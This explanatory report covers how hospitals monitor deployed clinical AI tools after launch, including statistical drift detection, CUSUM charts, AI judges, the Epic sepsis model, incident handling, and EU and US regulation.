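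Participants in the NIST workshops complained that logs are scattered across many computer systems, and they asked how to review them without invading people's privacy. Removing names may not be enough, since the times and details of someone's activities can identify them.

The sample has to include cases in which the system found nothing. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays, because their ordinary work would no longer reveal the software's mistakes.

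Such a sample can be uninformative. The hypothetical hospital has 820 unflagged scans a month, ten of them with a bleed. If a second radiologist reads 100 of the 820, she will find about 1.2 missed bleeds on average, or about 2.4 if the tool's sensitivity falls to 80 per cent. The safety officer could not tell these two cases apart with only one month's results, and so also needs later scans, surgical findings and the bleeds that the reporting radiologists caught without a flag.

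The baseline should come from the hospital's own silent trial or first months of use, because the vendor's figures describe other patients. Someone also has to decide in advance how large a departure from the baseline should trigger an alert. Rao and colleagues list both tasks among the gaps in current practice, and participants in their workshops did not agree on how often to monitor.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

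Analysts can often detect a change in a system's inputs before they know whether it matters. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). They divide the inputs into groups and compare each group's share at baseline, *b*, with its share now, *a*:

PSI = sum of (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

Suppose the share of scans from the hospital's new scanner rises from 10 to 30 per cent, so the share from the others falls from 90 to 70. The index is

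(0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30 / 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70 / 0.90) = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

An index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, according to a rule of thumb from credit scoring. A value of 0.27 is therefore a reason to check the tool's results on images from the new scanner. It doesn't show that the tool is making more errors, because the error rate will be the same as before if the tool reads images from both kinds of scanner equally well.

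The index can also be high by chance. If an analyst sorts patients into ten equal age groups and looks at only 50 scans, the index will average roughly 0.2 even when nothing has changed.

The opposite problem, called concept drift, occurs when the right answers change for the same inputs. For example, if the neurosurgeons began to treat tiny bleeds they used to leave alone, the second readers would start to mark them as bleeds. The scans would look the same, so the PSI would stay near zero, but the tool would miss more of what the hospital counts as a bleed.

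*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changed inputs, concept drift and worse performance. Analysts can test for changed inputs straight away because they need no other data, but they usually need ground truth to find out whether performance has fallen.

### How many labelled cases it takes

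Take another invented system, which drafts letters to patients. Two per cent of its letters contain a serious error, and staff check 50 letters a day, chosen at random. The hospital wants to know if the error rate doubles to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of letters it needs is about

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

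which takes eight days. Staff would expect about eight errors in 390 letters at the old rate, and would raise the alarm at 13.

By the same formula, 69 bleeds would be enough to detect a fall in the CT tool's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. The hospital sees that many in three weeks, though it would have to establish the correct diagnosis in every case.

The 5 per cent chance of a false alarm applies to every test. If the hospital repeats its eight-day test all year, it should expect about two false alarms, and has a 90 per cent chance of at least one. It would get even more false alarms if an analyst checked the totals every day and raised the alarm at the first figure that looked bad.

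### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is meant for continual checking. The analyst keeps a running score that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each wrong letter adds ln(0.04 / 0.02), or 0.69, because an error is twice as likely if the error rate is 4 per cent as if it is 2. Each correct letter subtracts ln(0.98 / 0.96), or about 0.02, so it takes about 34 correct letters to cancel one error. At the usual error rate the score tends to fall back towards zero, but if errors become more frequent it climbs until it reaches a limit and sets off an alarm.

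The hospital chooses the limit. These are approximate averages for 50 checked letters a day:

| Limit | Time between false alarms while the error rate is 2% | Delay before an alarm once the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 66 days | 6 days |
| 4 | 200 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 570 days | 11 days |

With a limit of 2, staff would investigate about 19 false alarms a year and might well stop taking them seriously. A limit of 4 reduces that to about two a year, but staff would detect a real rise five days later. If the system writes 500 letters a day, about 50 more faulty ones would go out in that time. The right limit depends on how much harm a faulty letter does and how much work an investigation takes.

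The chart works best for the change it was designed to detect. With a limit of 4, a jump to 8 per cent would set off the alarm in two or three days, while a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent could go unnoticed for months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* also warns that many control charts come from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform than in a hospital. A busy winter with sicker patients can look like a fault in the software unless the analyst adjusts for it.

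### When the right answer comes late or never

These delays assume that staff know at once whether an output was right. If the answer arrives a month later, the alarm does too.

The VIOLA-AI study covered 2,167 patients over three months and used radiology reports as ground truth. The reports were ready 35 minutes after the scan on average, which is fast enough for daily monitoring. But a radiologist may miss the same faint bleed as the software, and may have been influenced by the software's result. Later scans and operations are better evidence, but they are available only after a delay and only for some patients. If a patient with a missed bleed goes home and dies, or goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never correct its record of "no bleed".

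*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome while waiting for the one the model predicts. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, analysts could check how well it predicts five-day survival. They would learn of a sudden fault more than three weeks sooner. But the early outcome is another proxy, and a model could get worse at predicting deaths in the third week without any change in its five-day results.

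### When treatment changes the outcome

Some systems predict an event that staff then try to prevent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and drugs, and the pressure doesn't fall. The prediction then looks wrong because it led doctors to give treatment that worked.

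Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 60 per cent risk of an event, and treatment then halves that risk. Thirty patients have the event instead of 60, and an analyst who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions.

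Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert prompts doctors to run more tests on the patients it flags, they will find more cases among those patients and miss similar cases among the others.

The CT tool is less exposed to the first of these problems than a predictive model, because the bleed is already there when the scan is taken and treatment can't remove it from the image. The second problem still applies, because radiologists who look harder at flagged scans will confirm more faint bleeds on them than on unflagged ones, which would raise the tool's measured sensitivity.

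### Failures hidden by averages

An AI system's overall performance can stay acceptable while one group of patients gets much worse results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the software had higher sensitivity for patients with neurological symptoms and higher specificity for patients with injuries. It also performed somewhat worse on night shifts.

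Suppose the invented tool finds 90 per cent of bleeds on most scanners but only 60 per cent on one scanner that takes a tenth of the scans. Its overall sensitivity would be 87 per cent, still above the 85 per cent at which the hospital would stop using it.

This is why the hospital calculates sensitivity separately for each scanner. It could do the same for shifts and groups of patients, but small groups provide little data. For a scanner with ten bleeds a month, it would take about seven months to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Testing more groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm each time. It therefore makes sense to choose the groups beforehand and to look first at those where a failure would do the most harm.

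### AI models as judges

Since human labels are slow and expensive, a hospital might use other AI models to check an AI system's output. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tried this with head CT. They trained five models to detect bleeds and ran them alongside a commercial detector on 2,919 scans. A radiologist could have more confidence in the detector's answer when more of the five models agreed with it. Once the models are running, the method needs no ground truth or access to the commercial product's internals.

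The detector was wrong in 35 per cent of cases when at least one of the five models disagreed with it, compared with 9 per cent when all five agreed. But all five agreed with 138 of the detector's 592 errors. Most of these scans showed extremely faint bleeds or something that looked very much like blood, and adding more models with the same weakness would not have helped.

The value of the warnings also depended on how common bleeds were. For reports of no bleed, Fang and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy clearly outweighed the false alarms (warnings about correct answers) only if 30 per cent of all scans had a bleed. At 5 per cent, false alarms affected 1.4 per cent of cases, and the relative gain in accuracy was 0.41 per cent.

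For text, the judge is usually a language model with written instructions. Imagine one that checks the hospital's letters, recognises 80 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the good ones. If 2 per cent of letters are faulty, it will object to 6.5 per cent of them, and if the true rate doubles, to 8 per cent. It would need to judge about 1,800 letters to detect the change as reliably as people could with 390. That may still be cheap. The hospital can also correct for the judge's mistakes. If *j* is the share of letters it objects to, *s* the share of faulty letters it recognises and *w* the share of good letters it wrongly objects to, the true error rate is

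(*j* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

With *j* at 8 per cent, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent.

The correction works only while *s* and *w* stay the same. If an update to the system introduces a new kind of error that the judge doesn't detect, the reported rate will barely change. If the judge is updated, the rate may jump even though the letters are no worse. People therefore have to keep labelling a random sample of letters, including ones the judge approved. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how human labelling and AI judges should fit together, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human checking as an open question.

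### What users reveal, and who is missing

A letter can be free of errors and still not help the person who receives it. Organisations mostly rely on ratings, complaints, surveys and records of use to find out whether a system meets people's needs.

Ratings are cheap, but few people give them, and those people are unusual. A workshop participant remarked that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and that 20 per cent of the dissatisfied leave a rating but only 2 per cent of the others do. The organisation gets 20 bad ratings and 18 good ones, and it might think that half its users are dissatisfied. Changes in the ratings are more useful than their level, provided that people's reasons for rating stay the same. (Ratings have a further problem once they become a training target, as OpenAI found.)

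A complaint can describe a problem nobody thought to measure. But people complain only if they know something went wrong, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble. A patient whose scan waited at the bottom of the queue will probably never learn why. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, reports of harm are insufficient by themselves because people report so few of the problems they have with medical devices.

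Surveys and interviews can reach people who don't complain and can reveal needs that logs would not show. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, used a program that aligns two kinds of scan. They told its developers that it saved them a lot of time and that they wished it worked with more of the radioactive tracers used in imaging. The developers wrote in *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) that without this feedback they would not have known what to do next.

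Usage logs cover everyone who uses the system, but they are easy to misread. Cook and colleagues tried four measures of how much radiologists used their software, and each was flawed. Counting runs overstates use, because the software processes many scans automatically, whether or not anyone looks at the results. Counting clicks on "accept" or "reject" understates it, because a radiologist can read a result without clicking. Orders for an analysis don't always match the analyses that run. Counting mentions in radiologists' reports also misses some use, because they often use a result without mentioning it.

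The conversations in a chatbot's logs are much richer material, but they are also private. Anthropic's Clio analyzes such conversations in aggregate, so analysts can see what people use the company's models for without reading each person's chats. This could reveal a need the developers hadn't planned for, such as many people asking for help with the same government form. But stronger privacy protection leaves analysts with less detail. If such a tool showed only topics with at least 1,000 conversations, analysts would miss 200 people with a rare disease who had all received the same bad advice.

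Rao and colleagues also report limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. The tool can't establish what a user intended, its findings may not apply to other companies' systems, and conversations don't show the full effects of AI on society. For example, a conversation about a headache may end because the advice was good or because the user gave up.

All four sources miss people who stopped using the system, never began, or are affected by it without using it, like the patients in the CT queue. An employer may not even see all its users, since some staff ask a chatbot work questions through personal accounts. Workshop participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. To find people missing from its logs, a hospital would have to contact a random sample of patients or staff, including some who have never opened the software.

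### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. It found an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic, the model's developer, had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that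 the model failed to identify two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three of them, covering more than 900,000 cases, and reports an overall score of 0.65. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores at different hospitals range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

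If the model performed poorly at a hospital from its first day, a chart that compared each month with the one before might never have revealed the problem, because performance may not have fallen. Without a drop, a CUSUM chart that used the first month as its baseline would not have raised an alarm either. To find the problem, the hospital had to compare the model's scores with its own patients' diagnoses at least once.

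Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

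The new model's results also depended heavily on the hospital. To detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one system needed a cut-off score of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its cut-off from elsewhere could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Even with the right cut-off, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed it in the next 12 hours.

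These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. The model would therefore have given a usable warning in about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there, rather than 60 per cent.

The new model's alerts may have made it look more accurate than it was. The study counted an infection as suspected when doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient might then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates after the change of model were in line with earlier ones, which makes a large effect less likely. The hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old version.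 The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

### Monitoring in radiology departments

The Mayo Clinic's radiology developers have put 17 of their own AI programs into use since 2019, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook and colleagues began monitoring them systematically in spring 2024, with daily automatic alerts, weekly charts and a full yearly review of each program. Before that, they often learned of a fault when a radiologist reported a missing result.

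The team also found problems unrelated to accuracy. Weekly runs of a program that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because technologists had changed the text label on a type of scan, and the hospital's computers no longer sent those scans to the program. Counting the runs revealed this fault, which no test of the program itself would have found. In another case, use of one program rose suddenly because a single new user had been approving its results by mistake, so the team improved its training materials.

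The most instructive fault was in a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its monthly failure rate kept rising through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5 per cent. The specialists who used its output reported failures individually, and each looked different. The annual review found that many came from a new type of CT scanner, but that the scanner was only part of the explanation. The program failed on very large images and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced. It ran for over an hour on some of these scans before failing, while a specialist could do the job by hand in 44 minutes. The team stopped sending such images to the program and began developing a new model.

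The clinic's automatic alerts picked up technical failures, high memory use and unfamiliar inputs, such as scans from a new scanner model. The clinic mostly relied on staff to notice and report results that were complete but wrong. This account comes from the team that did the work and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients benefited.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to detect problems without ground truth. They ran old chest X-rays from two British hospital groups through two commercial AI products, as if they were arriving in daily work. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

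For each finding, such as an enlarged vessel, the researchers estimated from a patient's age and sex how likely the product was to report it. A CUSUM chart tracked whether the product was reporting the finding much more or less often than expected. They set the limits by simulating 5,000 runs with no change, so that each chart had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Most charts stayed within their limits, but four findings set off an alarm. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, since the researchers ran many charts and didn't adjust for that. Without ground truth, they couldn't tell whether the product had begun to make mistakes or the patients had changed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

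The study also addressed the human factors that NIST's workshop participants had found neglected. At each hospital group, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI didn't change at one group but rose from an estimated 70 per cent to more than 80 at the other. The rise could be automation bias, or the readers may have learned that the AI was usually right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two. Readers at the second group were also less experienced and fitted the sessions around their clinical duties. A hospital that saw such a rise could use planted errors to investigate the cause.

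Results for the images and the AI's output exist for only one of the two groups, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers did not extract the other group's data within that time.

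## From a warning to a correction: who acts, and what the law requires

Suppose the invented hospital's figures for October show that the CT tool flagged only 80 of 100 bleeds. The alert goes to the clinical safety officer, who can't retrain the model and may not even have permission to switch it off. Going from the alert to a repaired tool takes eight steps, and each needs people with the right information and enough authority and time.

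| Step | Who acts | Information they need | Authority they need | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Safety officer | The missed cases, with scanner, software version and score | To call in a radiologist the same day | Hours |
| Diagnosis | Safety officer, senior radiologist, provider | Results for each scanner; the provider's own tests of the images | To send images to the provider | Days |
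| Restriction or shutdown | Duty radiologist, then the safety committee | Which patients the fault affects; how staff will manage without the tool | To switch the tool off without asking a manager | Minutes |
| Notice | Medical director, provider | Which patients, staff and other hospitals the fault affects | To admit an error to patients and outsiders | Same day for staff, longer for patients |
| Repair | Provider | The failed scans, with correct diagnoses | To change the model and release it | Weeks or months |
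| New user test | Radiologists, a tester from outside the repair team | Scans that the provider has not used | To reject the repair | Weeks |
| Return to use | Safety committee | Test results; conditions for stopping again | To approve the tool scanner by scanner | Two months or more |
| Revision of the metric | Safety committee, with clinicians and patients | What the old metric concealed | To change the hospital's targets | The next scheduled review |

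The hospital needn't keep to this order. If patients are in danger, it should restrict the tool before anyone knows the cause.

### From the alert to the off switch

A tool with a true sensitivity of 90 per cent would flag 80 or fewer of 100 bleeds in only about one month in 500, so the safety officer treats the drop as real. Lost images are not the cause, because all 20 unflagged scans were logged as reaching the server. The drop appears only on the scanner that arrived on 1 October, where the tool flagged 17 of 30 bleeds, or 57 per cent. On the older machines it flagged 63 of 70, the usual 90 per cent.

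The hospital can get this far on its own, but it needs the provider to find out why the model missed 13 bleeds on the new scanner. If the model scored those scans just below the cut-off, the provider could lower the cut-off for that scanner, but this would cause more false alarms. If it scored them no higher than scans without a bleed, no cut-off would separate the two, and the provider would have to retrain the model.

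Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether to switch the tool off. Even on the new scanner, it moves 17 patients a month to the front of the queue, and they would lose their place without it. But it fails to flag the other 13, who wait behind them, and the missing flag may reassure whoever reads their scans. The new scanner produces only about 300 scans a month, or ten a day, so the hospital can switch the tool off there and have radiologists read each scan as it arrives. The tool can stay on for the older scanners. If nobody had recorded which scanner took each image, the hospital would have had to stop the tool everywhere or let the fault continue.

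Rollback, the return to an earlier version of the software, is often the fastest remedy when an update causes the problem, as it did with GPT-4o. It wouldn't help here, because the problem came from a change to the scanner, not the software. A hospital that wants the option should have a contract that requires the provider to keep the old version and its settings, make sure it still works with the hospital's other systems, and let someone at the hospital order a rollback at any hour.

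### Limits agreed in advance

The hospital had already agreed to stop using the tool if its sensitivity fell below 85 per cent. With 100 bleeds a month, a sound tool falls below that limit by chance about once in two years, which is tolerable. For a single scanner with 30 bleeds a month, the same limit would cause a false alarm about one month in six, and staff would soon stop believing the alarms. If the hospital acted only when the tool missed seven or more of the 30, false alarms would come about once in three years, and October's 13 misses would still far exceed that threshold.

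Each limit needs an action and a named person to take it. It makes sense for the tool to be easier to stop than to restart, so any duty radiologist might be allowed to switch it off, while only the safety committee could switch it back on. Some triggers need no statistics, such as a death after a missed bleed or an hour in which no scans reach the server.

Real hospitals often lack such plans. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* develops a checklist for Britain's National Health Service from problems in earlier deployments, such as a shortage of stopping criteria agreed in advance and no clear route for a clinician who disagreed with the AI. The researchers applied it retrospectively to two deployments and found that data protection and procurement had been fairly complete at launch, but staff readiness, local testing and stopping rules had been less so. The sample is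 tiny, and they didn't formally check whether different raters would give the deployments similar scores.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system. She is fictional, a composite of real nurses' experiences, so the story can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates why a hospital should test its escalation route one night by calling the number.

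Research offers little help with choosing the limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of other reviews, says future studies still have to determine, among other things, which metrics should trigger action.

### Incidents and near misses

Suppose that, of the 13 patients with unflagged bleeds on the new scanner, radiologists diagnosed ten within minutes because the queue happened to be short. Two others waited more than an hour, and the last went home with a report that said "no bleed" and came back two days later, unable to speak. The hospital would record the last three cases as incidents, meaning errors that may have harmed somebody, and the other ten as near misses, meaning errors that could have done harm but didn't.

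The ten near misses suggest a problem with the scanner. A committee that looked only at the worst case might correctly conclude that a tired radiologist had missed a bleed, but overlook the scanner. Near misses are also easier to discuss because nobody has to defend a bad outcome. For each one, the committee needs to know what the screen showed, how long the scan waited and what caught the error.

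Near misses can easily go unreported, because a radiologist who diagnoses a bleed promptly has little reason to fill in a form. Software could list every case in which the final report mentions a bleed and the tool raised no flag. But that list would leave out the patient who went home, because his report didn't mention a bleed. To find others like him, a radiologist would have to reread the scans from the new machine that the tool didn't flag. There were about 256 of these in October, if the false alarm rate on that machine was the usual one, and rereading them at five minutes each would take about 21 hours.

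Staff need to hear about the fault the same day, and the screen should show that the tool is off for the new scanner. The medical director should tell the three patients what happened, including the software's part in it. The hospital also has to tell the provider, even if it has already dealt with its own problem, because only the provider can tell which other hospitals use the same scanner. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about incidents, data and model components as an obstacle to every kind of monitoring, and practitioners repeatedly asked them for guidance on tracking incidents.

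### Repair and return to use

Once the provider has retrained the model, the hospital should test it on scans other than the 13 it reported as failures, since the provider probably trained on those. It could run the new version silently on incoming scans, but it would need 69 bleeds to tell a sensitivity of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent, and collecting that many on that scanner takes more than two months. Pooling results with another hospital that has the same machine would be quicker.

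The radiologists also need a new user test, because a retrained model may make different mistakes, such as flagging calcium that the old version ignored, and people who remember October may distrust correct flags. If the test, which should include some planted errors, goes well, the tool can return for one shift a day with the limits still in force.

The safety committee then changes the metric so that the hospital reports sensitivity for each scanner. It also adds a rule that the tool stays off on any new scanner until a silent trial is complete. This rule would have prevented 13 of October's 20 misses.

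### What the provider knows and what the hospital knows

The provider knows which images the model was trained on, what changed in each version and which faults other customers have reported. It usually doesn't learn what happened to a patient after the scan, but the hospital can find out. The hospital also knows its scanners, its staffing and how often radiologists overrule a flag. In October, the hospital could tell that the new scanner was causing the problem, but only the provider knew enough to decide whether to adjust the cut-off or retrain the model.

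Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. A provider may worry about sales and lawsuits, and a hospital may not want to disclose that it sent a patient home with a bleed. Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question. A contract can settle some of this in advance by requiring notice before every update, access to the logs and a deadline for investigating a failed scan.

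Organisations commonly buy AI from outside providers. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of these leaders, 93 per cent said their organisations used third-party AI. Most of those organisations had evaluated the tools, but only 44 per cent of the leaders reported a dedicated environment for testing them. Without one, a hospital may be unable to replay a failed scan, and then has to rely on the AI provider's explanation of what went wrong.

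Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by an IT company, divides responsibility among three parties. The manufacturer is responsible for the product, the hospital for choosing, testing and monitoring it, and the clinician for the final decision. The division is less clear in the October case, where all three failed a little and the clinician's failure is the easiest to see.

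### Whether clinicians stay involved after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software goes live.

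That goes further than the finding. Yesil gives no title, authors or journal for the review, so a reader can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as "formal". Some studies may also have left out oversight that existed. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how developers involve clinical staff, found reporting so inconsistent and selective that it was often unclear how far staff were involved or for how long. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of all deployments, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with as many as 22 per cent of deployments having it (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The Mayo Clinic's radiology developers, with their weekly charts and yearly reviews, are an example of the oversight said to be missing.

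The broader worry is still plausible. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded and even more rarely required.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act makes some of it compulsory. The table gives the main duties for high-risk systems in the version adopted in 2024.

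| Article | Who has to act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system |
| 26: use | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; monitor; suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if there is a risk; keep logs for at least six months |
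| 72: post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, according to a plan |
| 73: serious incidents | Provider | Report once a causal link is reasonably likely, at most 15 days after learning of the incident (10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure); investigate and correct |

Article 14 sets no figure for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider could arguably meet much of it with a clear display, a warning about automation bias and an off switch, even if radiologists still missed half of the tool's mistakes. Six months of logs may also not be enough. The Mayo Clinic's team recognised the fault in its artery program at a yearly review, after failures had been rising for much of the year.

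Missed bleeds are hard to handle through incident reporting. A tool with 90 per cent sensitivity misses one bleed in ten when working as intended, so a single miss is weak evidence of a malfunction. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and physical harm falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This requirement suits the October case better, but it depends on hospitals telling the manufacturer about their near misses.

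An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which includes the CT tool.

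A provider probably has no duties under Articles 72 and 73 before the later dates. The two articles are outside the postponed sections, so the act's general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to them. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are in Section 1, which is postponed.

A tool already on the market by 2 August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule.) So a hospital that buys the CT tool in 2027 might use it for years without the protection of Article 14. A provider might also put off a thorough redesign to keep an old product outside these rules.

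According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a repair to a system already under the act requires a new conformity assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. The assessment checks that the system meets the requirements. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider described at the first assessment are exempt, so providers have a reason to plan for new scanners from the start. A notified body, the independent organisation that certifies such products, can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the provider doesn't correct a failing system in time.

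According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the Omnibus limits some AI Act requirements for medical devices where device law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, so manufacturers could learn the details only a year before they have to comply.

Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still unfinished. The Commission can write its own specifications if standards don't arrive, but the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards or specifications are ready.

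McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the act requires an overseer with competence, training and authority, but that nobody says exactly how to provide one. Article 14 does list what the overseer must be able to do. But a hospital won't find in the act how much training is enough, or how many scans one radiologist can properly oversee in a shift.

### The American rules

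The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, addresses many of the same issues but has no legal force. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", it recommends that organisations assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves unexpectedly, plan for monitoring and incident response, and tell affected people about errors. A hospital could build its eight steps from this list.

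That is typical of American health care. Mount Sinai researchers examined 240 health AI policies published between 2016 and 2025 by more than 100 organizations, some of them international. Most of the policies were advisory, and most of those with a large effect were state laws, according to TechTarget's *Health AI governance is growing, but lacks unified policy frameworks*.

The binding federal rules mainly cover the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many AI devices through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can also get a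 plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application, much like the European exemption.

FDA clearance is weak evidence that a device helps patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices cleared up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for outcomes such as death or readmission. Radiology devices made up 78 per cent of the total, but only 1 per cent of them had such a link. The search relied on PubMed and on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials, though hardly enough to change the conclusion. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* accordingly warns buyers not to treat market authorisation as proof that a tool is safe in their own hospital.

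Some software never goes through FDA review. Cognizant notes that the Epic Sepsis Model was deployed as decision support without FDA clearance, which left hospitals to govern it. Even when the FDA clears a CT tool, it doesn't decide how many radiologists are on duty or whether one of them may switch the tool off. European law does give the deployer its own duties.

### The moral crumple zone

A radiologist had signed the report of the patient who went home in October, and may be blamed for the automated system's failure. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation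 behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that height stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make errors, but their last few minutes got more attention than the sudden handover and the years of automation that had left them out of practice.

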